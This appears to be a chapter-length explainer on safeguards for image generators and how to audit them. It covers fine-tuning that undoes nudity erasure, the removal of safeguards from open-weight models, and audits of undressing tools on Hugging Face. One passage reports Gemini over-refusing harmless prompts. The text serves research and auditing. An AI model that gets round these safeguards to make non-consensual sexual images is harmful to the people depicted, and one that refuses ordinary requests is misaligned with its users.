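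An output filter checks the finished picture, however the user worded the request, and the same filter can serve several generators. To enforce this rule well, it would need to compare the picture with the uploaded photo and check whether the person's clothes have been removed. A simple nudity detector makes many mistakes. NudeNet, a widely used one, flagged 67.9% of the images that unprotected FLUX.1-dev generated from one set of adversarial prompts, while LlavaGuard, which assesses safety more broadly, rated only 11.5% of them unsafe. Farashah and colleagues examined pictures that NudeNet still flagged after TEA and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. An operator using NudeNet as a filter would block such pictures, and one using it for testing would conclude that a working safeguard had failed.

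When a deadline is close, it makes sense to start with the instruction and the filter, because the operator can correct either without changing the generator. Training the generator becomes worthwhile if too many banned pictures still reach the filter.

### Gemini's pause and rules that reach too far

A rule can also do harm when it applies to requests it wasn't meant for. In February 2024, three weeks after Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, users noticed that it showed people of many ethnicities in historical scenes where this was inaccurate, such as among German soldiers of the Second World War. Google then stopped the app from generating images of people.

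Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024). Google wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce images of a range of people, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also wrote that, over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, which it wrongly treated as sensitive.

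Raghavan didn't say which part of the system caused either fault. The app used the generator Imagen 2, and Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the image feature, which could mean training a model's weights or adjusting its instructions. A rewriter that added varied ethnicities to every prompt about people would explain the historical pictures. OpenAI had given DALL·E 3's rewriter a similar task, which led to the varied potato citizens. Training Imagen 2 to draw more varied people could have had the same effect, as could a program that chose the most varied pictures from a larger batch. Google could have told these explanations apart by sending the same prompts directly to Imagen 2 and looking at every picture it drew.

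An image generator normally draws something for any prompt, so the refusals more likely came from the language model that handled the conversation or from a filter around it. If so, correcting the instruction about variety would not have stopped the refusals.

Google began to bring back pictures of people in late August 2024, about six months later, with a new generator, Imagen 3. Because the generator had changed, we can't tell how long the original faults took to fix. Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the pictures returned, which Google would have needed even if one badly worded instruction had caused the whole problem.

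## What survives when the weights are public

Google could stop Gemini from drawing people because every request went through Google's servers. A developer that publishes a generator's weights gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the generator on their own computer and train it further, and the developer cannot change or recall the copies.

Anyone who downloads the generator gets its weights, $\theta$. The rewriter's instructions and weights, $\phi$, stay with the service unless the developer publishes them too, and even then each user chooses whether to run the rewriter.

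| Safeguard | In a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriter | The host runs it on every request | Works only if the person running the generator adds one |
| Output filter | The host checks every image | Works only if the person running the generator adds one |
| Safety training | Part of the weights | Comes with the weights, but further training can weaken it |
| Suspending accounts | The host can act on repeated attempts | There is no account to suspend |
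| A new rule | Applies to everyone once the host updates the system | Reaches only people who install the new version |

A company can also download an open-weight model and offer it on a website behind its own rewriter and filter. People who use that website get the same kinds of protection as users of a closed model, so the protection depends on who runs the copy.

Removing a model from one website does little if people have already saved it. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) traces the rise of such models using metadata from thousands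 of model variants on the same two sites.

The sites that distribute models still have some influence, because few people search widely for a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models, including the open video generator Wan, and that a few sites distribute most of Wan's variants. A ban on those sites would make existing copies harder to find but would not remove them.

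### Harmless fine-tuning can bring nudity back

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded generator want to teach it a style or a subject. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, tested whether this ordinary fine-tuning damages safety training. They used ESD or SDD, a related erasure method, to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of cartoon pictures. They checked by hand that no picture showed overt nudity, and they kept harmful words out of the captions. The Danbooru set, anime drawings by users of a website, was deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe.

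They then gave each generator explicit and suggestive prompts, and the detector NudeNet counted the images with exposed body parts:

| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, as a LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
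| SDD, as a LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

The first row serves as a control. Fine-tuning made the unprotected generator draw slightly less nudity, so training on the cartoons did not itself increase nudity, and the increases in the other rows must come from a loss of protection. Before fine-tuning, the generator with ESD applied to all its weights was 45 points below the unprotected one. After both were fine-tuned, the gap was still 29 points with Pokémon but only 12.5 points with Danbooru.

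NudeNet makes many mistakes, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But its mistakes could explain the pattern only if it made more of them on the protected generators than on the unprotected one, which seems unlikely.

The nudity came back early, before the generator had properly learned the cartoon style. Stopping training as soon as the pictures look right would therefore not avoid the problem. The number of training pictures, from five to 848, also mattered. With few pictures, safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Larger sets did more damage over time, and with some of them SDD's share of unsafe images reached 70%.

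The safety training sometimes survived fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues applied ESD to all the weights and then fine-tuned with a LoRA on Pokémon, the share of images that a classifier rated unsafe barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When both steps used a LoRA, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. But a developer cannot control how others fine-tune a published model, so the better combination offers little assurance.

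Other erased concepts returned too. ESD had lowered the match between the generator's pictures and the titles of Van Gogh's paintings from 0.31 to 0.17. Fine-tuning on cartoons, none of which were his, raised it to 0.22 on average.

The evidence is thinner for FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. Before fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, it put a signature in 3% of its pictures when the prompt asked for one. Afterwards it did so in 25%, although the Pokémon pictures had no signatures. Kim and colleagues also show examples of more explicit pictures after fine-tuning, but they did not measure how common these were. The signatures are good evidence that a suppressed ability can return. They do not show that a particular safeguard failed, because Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, has not published how much safety training the model received.

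### Keeping the safety LoRA separate

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause by treating each stage of training as an addition to the weights. With the original weights $W_0$, a safety LoRA and a fine-tuning LoRA, the final weights are

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

Suppose that safety training lowers one of an image generator's weights from 1.0 to 0.6, and that cartoons, like most pictures, are easiest to draw at 1.0. Fine-tuning the model on cartoons then raises the weight back to 1.0 and removes the protection, even though none of the cartoons is unsafe.

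An experiment by Kim and colleagues supported this account. When they subtracted the fine-tuning LoRA from the original generator, the generator drew less nudity, even when given explicit prompts. The fine-tuning LoRA had evidently learned something like the reverse of the safety LoRA, along with the cartoon style.

Their remedy is to detach the safety LoRA before fine-tuning and attach it again afterwards. In the example, the weight is at 1.0 during fine-tuning, so the cartoons give it no reason to move. Adding the safety LoRA's −0.4 at the end brings it to 0.6, as intended. With $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$ for a fine-tuning LoRA trained in this way, the final weights are

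$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

This worked well against nudity. With SDD, 3.7% of images showed exposed body parts before fine-tuning, and between 1.5% and 2.3% did after it. With ESD, the share was 4.5% before fine-tuning, 2.5% after fine-tuning on Pokémon and 8.5% after fine-tuning on Danbooru. The generator also learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

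The results were weaker on a broader range of harmful content. Before fine-tuning, the safety LoRA had reduced the share of inappropriate images only from 82.0% to 41.4%. After fine-tuning, the share averaged 48.7% with the separate LoRA and 66.6% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The method stops fine-tuning from learning to cancel the safety LoRA, but two LoRAs trained separately can still interfere when added together.

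This method suits a company that fine-tunes generators for its customers. The company keeps the original weights on its own servers, trains each customer's LoRA without the safety LoRA, and attaches both whenever the customer requests a picture. With a public download, the user holds both files and can leave out the safety LoRA. It then protects people who choose to use it, such as a teacher who fine-tunes a generator for a class and doesn't want it to start drawing nudes. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

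### What fine-tuning does to an edited model

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, asked the same question about closed-form edits, which change weights by formula. They used UCE to remove unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell, then fine-tuned the edited models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1,220 captioned Naruto-style pictures. People judged the images generated from 50 randomly chosen unsafe prompts in I2P, and their agreement was good (0.717, where 1 is perfect).

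| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by built-in filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned without the edit | 38 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned on all weights | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned with LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
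| Edited, then fine-tuned with DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For FLUX, He and colleagues report that 12 of the 43 images first judged safe (28%) received another label after fine-tuning. That figure is inconsistent with their totals, which show 40 safe images after fine-tuning. If 12 images had left the safe group, nine others would have had to join it, but only seven were outside it. The totals are probably more reliable, and they show a smaller change. Unsafe images rose from three to seven, which could easily be due to chance with 50 prompts.

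A comparison with the unedited model suggests that fine-tuning weakened the edit. Before fine-tuning, the edit reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3. After fine-tuning, the edited model produced 7 and the unedited model 9, so the reduction shrank from 8 images to 2.

Stable Diffusion's results are harder to interpret because its built-in filter replaced some images with black ones. After fine-tuning all the weights, the filter blocked nothing, and the numbers of safe and unsafe images both rose. Some of the new unsafe images may be ones the filter used to block. With LoRA, the filter still blocked four images, but the number of unsafe images rose from two to 11, one more than the original model produced. With DoRA, there were only five unsafe images, although He and colleagues found that it damaged edits the most overall.

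The LoRA result is surprising because the fine-tuning did not change the weights that UCE had edited. UCE edits the cross-attention layers, while He and colleagues applied their LoRA only to the text encoder. A likely explanation is that UCE's formula covers only the vectors that the original encoder produced for the banned words. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, it produces a slightly different vector for the same word.

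Fine-tuning also weakened edits made for fairness. UCE had moved the gender ratio in pictures of a "CEO" from 0.88 to an even 0.50, and fine-tuning all the weights moved it back up to 0.70. Averaged over six professions, the ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.55 with the edit and then rose to 0.61 after fine-tuning. He et al. advise developers to repeat an edit after any fine-tuning. With UCE, repeating the edit takes seconds.

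These two studies leave out the methods that best resisted adversarial prompts, such as AdvUnlearn, EraseFlow and TEA. Resistance to prompts does not imply resistance to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights that a prompt has to get past.

### Removing data and training for durability

Fine-tuning on cartoons could bring nudity back because Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw it. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a collection that includes sexual pictures. A developer can instead remove such pictures before training, which leaves little for harmless fine-tuning to bring back.

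Filtering the training data is the most thorough way to put a rule into the weights, but also the slowest to change. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter has to retrain the whole generator or use erasure instead. Kim and colleagues note that perfect filtering is difficult. Strict filtering can also degrade images of acceptable subjects close to the banned one, as erasure does.

Removing data also doesn't stop someone from adding what the developer left out. The models of real people that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face show how readily users teach a generator new subjects. Removing data could not have prevented this, because a generator can learn the face of someone who wasn't in its original training data. Data removal therefore protects well against accidents, but it mainly makes deliberate misuse take more work.

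Tamper-resistant training accepts that the generator may know the banned concept and tries to make the safety training harder to undo. The developer simulates later fine-tuning during safety training and penalizes the generator if it becomes unsafe. One way to write the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{quality}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_D\big[\, L_{\text{unsafe}}(F_k(\theta, D)) \,\big]$$

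Here $F_k(\theta, D)$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps of fine-tuning on a dataset $D$. The first term keeps ordinary pictures good, the second measures how readily the fine-tuned generator draws banned ones, and $\lambda$ balances the two. With $k = 0$, this is ordinary safety training, which doesn't account for later fine-tuning.

The simulation adds a lot of computation to training. If $k$ is 50, each update of the real weights requires 50 practice updates first. The protection may also fail against fine-tuning that differs from the practice runs or lasts longer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same ESD model produced exposed body parts in 17.8% of images after fine-tuning on one cartoon dataset and in 40.0% after another, so a developer who practised only on the first would have greatly underestimated the risk. A fair test should use datasets that were not used in training. It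 should also measure how much fine-tuning raises the unsafe rate to that of an unprotected generator, because protection that lasts weeks is much more useful than protection that lasts a few minutes.

It is hard to measure how often people deliberately remove a model's protections. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The article is about models that could help with cyberattacks, so the count doesn't show how many are image generators. It does show that people commonly and openly remove safeguards.

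### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

A published model often runs on someone else's server, where safeguards are still possible. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", free demonstrations that let people use a model in a web browser. In the summer of 2026, before the EU ban on nudification apps began to apply, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined how well Spaces were protected. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests, each with a different measure.

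One audit covered the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3%, or about 15, had any code to check the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The audit looked only for safeguards that a Space's author had written into the code, so it would not have counted safety training in the model's weights. The language model may also have missed some checks.

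In the second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin asked each of the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces, in six plain words, to undress the woman in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models did it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, called these the most popular tools, but the ranking was Hugging Face's default order of "relevance", which isn't a count of users. The result shows that such models were easy to find, but nine models and one prompt are too few to estimate a rate for the site's 1.5 million Spaces.

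For the third test, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message without making a picture. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable, so the targets were overwhelmingly ordinary people, though some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

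Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. The figure may instead be too high, because every request failed, and a user determined to get a nude picture may have tried more wordings than someone who wanted to remove a background. People whom other services had refused may also have been more likely to use these Spaces. The figure describes these Spaces in that week, but it is high enough that any host of such tools should expect sexual use.

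Hugging Face's policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. US Senator Maggie Hassan described the company's response to the findings in a letter she sent it on 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress. Citing WIRED magazine, she wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and had said it was working on it. The company also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what it had tried and gave it until 20 August to answer.

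AI Forensics disputed the technical point. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that sends test pictures to Spaces and flags a Space if the output is sexual and the face still matches the one in the uploaded picture. ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) Of the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests automatically. The program found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

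This partly answers Hugging Face, because testing a Space before or after it goes online can be practical even if checking every user request is not. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that some Spaces cannot be queried in this way, that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, and that the program misses pictures of celebrities made without an upload. They also give no error rates, which a platform would need before removing Spaces automatically.

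AI Forensics mostly found missing safeguards that a host could still add. If Hugging Face or the Spaces' creators put a filter in front of those seven models, people could not get most such pictures through the Spaces. They could still download the models, but running them would take suitable hardware and some technical skill.

### Open and proprietary models on the same test

Open models also do worse than proprietary ones in many safety tests. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 unified models, two proprietary and 13 open, on 6,802 cases. For the image cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into four requests: to draw the picture from text, edit an existing image into it, combine two images into it, and reach it through a series of edits. All four requests have the same target, so differences between their results reflect the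 form of the request. The remaining cases ask for text.

Three models judged each result, and their combined scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.96). The table gives the share of requests that led to an unsafe image for the two proprietary models and five of the open ones.

| Model | From text | One edit | Two images combined | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
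| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The 12 open models that can generate images from text averaged 61% on that task, and only Nexus-GEN did better than Gemini. The ranking changes for harder tasks. All three open models that can combine images produced fewer unsafe results than either proprietary model.

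This does not mean that they were more careful. Lee and colleagues also rated the severity of each response, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless picture and 2 or 3 for an unsafe one. If $u$ is the share of unsafe pictures, $R$ the average rating and $s$ the average rating of the unsafe pictures, the share of refusals is

$$r = 1 - u + s\,u - R, \qquad 2 \le s \le 3$$

When GPT-5 draws from text, $u$ is 0.264 and $R$ is 0.78, so it must have refused between 48% and 75% of requests. When OmniGen2 combines images, $u$ is 0.261 and $R$ is 1.43, so it refused at most 9%, and at least 65% of its results were pictures that the judges considered harmless. Some of these may be deliberately safe versions of what the user asked for, but many are probably failed attempts at the task. A weak model can look safe because it cannot do the task, and it would stop looking safe as it improved.

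The larger gap, in generating images from text, is also hard to attribute to the weights being public. Researchers use GPT-5 and Gemini through their companies' services, which add filters and other safeguards, but they usually run open models without any. Lee and colleagues distinguish refusals by the proprietary models from refusals by the surrounding systems, but both lower the unsafe rate.

As with ChatGPT Images 2.0, users see only the unsafe pictures that the other safeguards miss. GPT-5's 26.4% could mean that the model draws unsafe pictures 30% of the time and the safeguards miss 88% of them, or that it draws them 60% of the time and the safeguards miss 44%. The weights alone would be much safer than those of most open models in the table in the first case, and about as unsafe in the second. Stan's comparison of the Hugging Face models with the hosted versions of Gemini and ChatGPT,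 which refuse to undress people, also leaves unclear how much of the difference comes from the weights.

The two groups of models also differ in other ways, including their training data, their size and how much their developers spent on safety. A researcher could isolate the effect of the surrounding safeguards by running one open model on the same prompts twice, once as a plain download and once behind a host's rewriter and filter. The researcher could then fine-tune the download on harmless pictures and run the prompts again to measure how much protection the weights keep.

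## What an auditor can check

An auditor can check whether a system follows a rule by reading its records or testing what it does. The auditor may work for the operator, for a regulator or independently. Who runs the generator largely determines what the auditor can see.

| Record | Who can see it in a hosted service | Who can see it in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction and its earlier versions | The operator | Whoever runs the rewriter |
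| Original and rewritten prompt | The operator, and users of some services | Whoever runs the rewriter |
| Reasoning trace | The operator, though users may get a summary | Whoever runs the model |
| Training data and reward | The developer | The developer, unless it publishes them too |
| Weights | The developer | Everyone |
| Filter decisions | The operator, though users learn that a request failed | Whoever runs the filter |

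### What the records contain

A written instruction is the easiest rule to audit because it is in plain language. But an operator can replace it within a day, so an auditor investigating a picture needs the text that applied when the picture was made. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses "safety prompts" to block requests before the image model starts, but it does not publish their wording.

Model versions are easier to identify. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for one of its programming interfaces (APIs), lists dated model names, such as gpt-image-2.5-sunburst-2026-09-08. The date identifies the image model but not the instructions and filters around it. Companies can also withdraw models they host. OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 from this interface in May 2026, so an outside auditor can no longer rerun a disputed prompt there, whereas anyone who saved a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022 can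 still test it.

The training data and the reward can help explain a failure. An auditor could have predicted SafeDiffusion-R1's blurred pictures from its first reward, which increased as the picture matched the prompt less. OpenAI names only broad sources for its training data, such as public information and material from partners. Open-weight developers may disclose no more than that, since they can release the weights without the data or the reward.

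When OpenAI's filters block a request, the developer can learn whether they blocked the input or the output, along with a coarse category such as "sexual". The error message doesn't include the classifier's scores. The developer also doesn't get the blocked picture, so they cannot tell whether the filter was right. Developers can choose less restrictive filtering, so an auditor has to record that setting with each test.

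The operator can learn much more than an outsider by running every filter on the same pictures. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the request filter caught 60 violating images that the image filter missed, so removing the request filter would have let those 60 through. An outsider can't calculate this from error messages. OpenAI also tested its biological safety monitor on 772 images, but reported only that its accuracy was comparable to that of its text-based system, without the figures outsiders would need to check that claim.

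If an auditor finds a picture online, a watermark may show where it came from. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* states that all images from its Gemini image models carry an invisible watermark called SynthID. OpenAI adds the same watermark to Images 2.5 pictures, along with metadata about their origin. Neither company says that the watermark or metadata records the prompt or the rewrite.

### Which services return the rewritten prompt

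Disclosure of rewritten prompts varies, even within one company. In OpenAI's Responses API, a language model revises the prompt before calling the image model, and OpenAI returns the new text in the revised_prompt field. In the Images API, developers send prompts straight to the image model, and OpenAI does not return this field for its current models. An auditor cannot conclude from the missing field that these models draw from the prompt exactly as written, because GPT-Image-2.6 plans before it renders.

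Google's Gemini 3 image models reason before generating an image, and developers cannot turn this off in the API. Developers can read a summary of the reasoning and see up to two trial images. The older Imagen models, which Google has since shut down, had a separate prompt rewriter that developers could switch off. When the rewriter was on, the service returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*.

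Alibaba's Qwen-Image also rewrites prompts by default, but developers can switch this off. According to Alibaba Cloud's text-to-image API reference, *千问-文生图API参考*, only the asynchronous interface, where the developer collects the result later, returns the prompt actually used. Runware, which hosts Qwen-Image 3.0, warns developers that the model usually draws from a different prompt than the one they send.

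Other hosts return the rewritten prompt in different ways. Venice rewrites a prompt only on request and returns the new version in a response header. fal's documentation for *Grok Imagine Image* describes a field for the enhanced prompt, but the field is empty in the example. An empty field could mean that the prompt was not rewritten or that the host did not return the new version.

### What a rewritten prompt proves

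OpenAI's documentation gives the example prompt "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. An auditor can compare the two prompts to see exactly how the system changed the text.

The rewritten prompt doesn't show why the language model made a change. The original is unclear about who has the scarf, and the model may have chosen the otter because that was the most likely reading or because it tends to write that way. This uncertainty matters more when the model may be enforcing a ban. Suppose a user asks for a named actor in swimwear, and the rewritten prompt describes "a person in a linen suit on a beach". The model may have applied a rule about real people or a broader rule against swimwear, or it may have dropped the actor's name and the swimwear by accident.

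An auditor can narrow down which detail in a prompt triggers a rewrite by changing one detail at a time and running each version repeatedly. For example, if the rewriter keeps swimwear in a prompt about an invented character but removes it when the prompt names real actors, the name is triggering the change. This test produces only text, so the auditor can use real names without making pictures of anyone. The rewriter's written instruction would then show whether the operator intended the change.

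The rewritten prompt doesn't prove that the picture followed it. The generator may still wrongly put the scarf on the cat, and a unified model may also have the original request in its context, which could affect the picture. UReason found that pictures often depart from a model's own plan. Reading the rewritten prompts checks only the rewriter, so an auditor also has to look at the pictures to check the whole system.

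### Testing a rule in the weights

Safety training changes weights that also affect many harmless pictures. An auditor can't read a rule such as "do not draw nudity" in those weights, so they have to generate images and count the failures.

#### When a test finds no failures

If each test has the same independent chance $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 tests,

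$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0099$$

If an auditor runs $n$ tests and finds no violations, the true violation rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

A small test can make a system look safer than the evidence supports. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the Sunburst model showed no unsafe images in the extremism category. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If so, the true rate of unsafe images in that category could be as high as 7.4%.

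Drawing each prompt several times helps less than adding new prompts, because pictures from one prompt tend to pass or fail together. If $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, $n$ pictures are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, ten pictures from each of 300 prompts are worth about 545 independent tests, not 3,000.

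The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Tests of UCE showed that an edited model can do fairly well on a standard set of prompts and still fail when a program searches for ways around the edit. An auditor therefore needs to test both ordinary prompts and attacks, and should report the results separately. A grader that misses a tenth of violations also raises the upper limit, from 1% to 1.1% when no violations are detected in 300 tests.

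#### Comparing two versions

Suppose that OpenAI's measured unsafe rates, 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst, were the true rates and an auditor tested each version on different prompts. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for a significant difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it is real. With $p_1 = 0.0164$ and $p_2 = 0.0109$, the test needs about 7,000 prompts per version, or 14,000 images in total.

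Running the same prompts through both versions can reduce this number. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the old version fails, and $c$ the share on which only the new one does. The number of prompts is then about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{b + c}{(b - c)^2}$$

The difference $b - c$ is still 0.55 percentage points. But prompts on which both versions fail no longer add noise, so the saving depends on how many failures the versions share.

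| Share of the new version's failures that the old version also has | Prompts needed | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance would produce | About 7,000 | About 14,000 |
| Half | About 4,300 | About 8,600 |
| All | About 1,400 | About 2,800 |

The saving is large only if the same prompts fail reliably. If a prompt produces an unsafe picture one time in ten, two versions will rarely both fail on it, even if they are identical.

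OpenAI used the same prompts for both versions and compared the results with an exact McNemar test. This test counts only the prompts on which the versions differ, and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if neither version were safer. Reaching the 5% threshold takes at least six such prompts, even if all of them favor the same version. In the sexual category, Images 2.0 seems to have failed on only four prompts, so even a successor that failed on none could not have shown a significant improvement. An auditor can therefore infer very little from the lack of one.

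The published categories also don't show how often a ban on sexualised images of real people fails. The "sexual" category may include images of invented people, and compromising pictures of real people fall under "other", together with religious satire and attempts to evade the safeguards. An auditor needs a separate test to measure the ban's failure rate.

### Finding the layer that failed

Suppose an operator runs a downloaded generator with its own rewriter and filter, and bans sexualised images of real people. A user asks for a named actor "leaving a film premiere in the rain", and the system returns a sexualised picture. The filter missed it, but either the rewriter or the generator could have introduced the sexual content.

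To check how rewriting a prompt affects the picture, the auditor saves the original prompt, the rewritten prompt, the seed and the version of every component. The seed is a number that determines the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings should reproduce the picture. The auditor then generates one picture from the original prompt and one from the saved rewrite, keeping the seed and everything else the same. Running the rewriter again would confuse the comparison because it might word the request differently.

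The auditor can put an invented name in both prompts to avoid making more sexualised pictures of the actor. Separately, the auditor can use an ordinary portrait prompt to test whether the generator draws a recognisable likeness of the actor. If the problem disappears with the invented name, the actor's name may have contributed to it, and the auditor would need the help of a consenting adult whom the generator can depict.

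One pair of pictures is weak evidence, since any change in wording can alter the whole scene. The auditor should repeat the comparison with many seeds and look at the rates:

| Violations with the rewriter off | Violations with the rewriter on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | The rewriter adds something that leads to the violation |
| Common | Common | The generator draws violations from either prompt, and the rewriter does not prevent them |
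| Common | Rare | The rewriter usually works, so the request may have bypassed it |
| Rare | Rare | The original failure was unlucky, or the test differs from the live system |

Suppose that, with the same 200 seeds, the original prompt produces four sexualised pictures and the rewrite produces 30. Two seeds fail with both prompts, two fail only with the original and 28 fail only with the rewrite. If the rewrite made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. The auditor finds that the rewrite added "soaked clothes clinging to the body". If deleting that phrase brings the count back to about four, the phrase is the cause, and the operator should change the rewriter's instruction.

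The generator still drew what the phrase described, and a safety-trained one might not have. To test that, the auditor can load different weights while keeping the rewrite, the seeds and any uploaded photo fixed. To test a change to the filter, they can run the 30 saved pictures through the old and new filters without generating new ones.

An auditor can run only parts of this test on hosted services. Alibaba Cloud lets users turn prompt rewriting on or off and set a seed, though it promises only that the same seed keeps results relatively stable. OpenAI lists no seed option for its image tool, but an auditor could compare its Responses API, which revises the prompt, with its Images API, which takes the prompt directly. Without seeds, the auditor can compare only overall rates, but about 70 images from each API are enough to detect a difference as large as 2% versus 15%. The live filters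 may also block many of the images the auditor needs to see.

### Looking inside the generator

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. If it worked well enough, an auditor could look for a banned ability in the weights without guessing which prompts bring it out.

For UReason, Yang and colleagues looked at which words the models attended to, but their stronger evidence that extra text interferes came from a behavioural test, in which they removed the text and generated the images again. An auditor can use attention to find text that might be worth removing, but not to show that removing it will help.

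Research on text encoders comes closer to providing a way to check a ban. The SafeText experiments suggest that much of a prompt's unsafe meaning is encoded in the direction of its embedding. The bound behind TEA relates the risk of nudity to how well a classifier can distinguish explicit prompts from harmless ones using their embeddings.

An auditor with the weights could train such a classifier. If it could still separate the two kinds of prompt, the information needed to draw nudity would still be reaching the generator. If it could not, that would be encouraging, but a better classifier might succeed. The result would also cover only the kinds of prompt tested, and not an uploaded photo that reaches the generator without passing through the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues still had to generate pictures to find out how well TEA resisted attacks.

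An auditor can't yet use any of these methods to certify that a generator won't produce banned images. For now, they are most useful for choosing which prompts to test. An outside auditor can't use them on a hosted service unless the company provides access to the model's internal workings.
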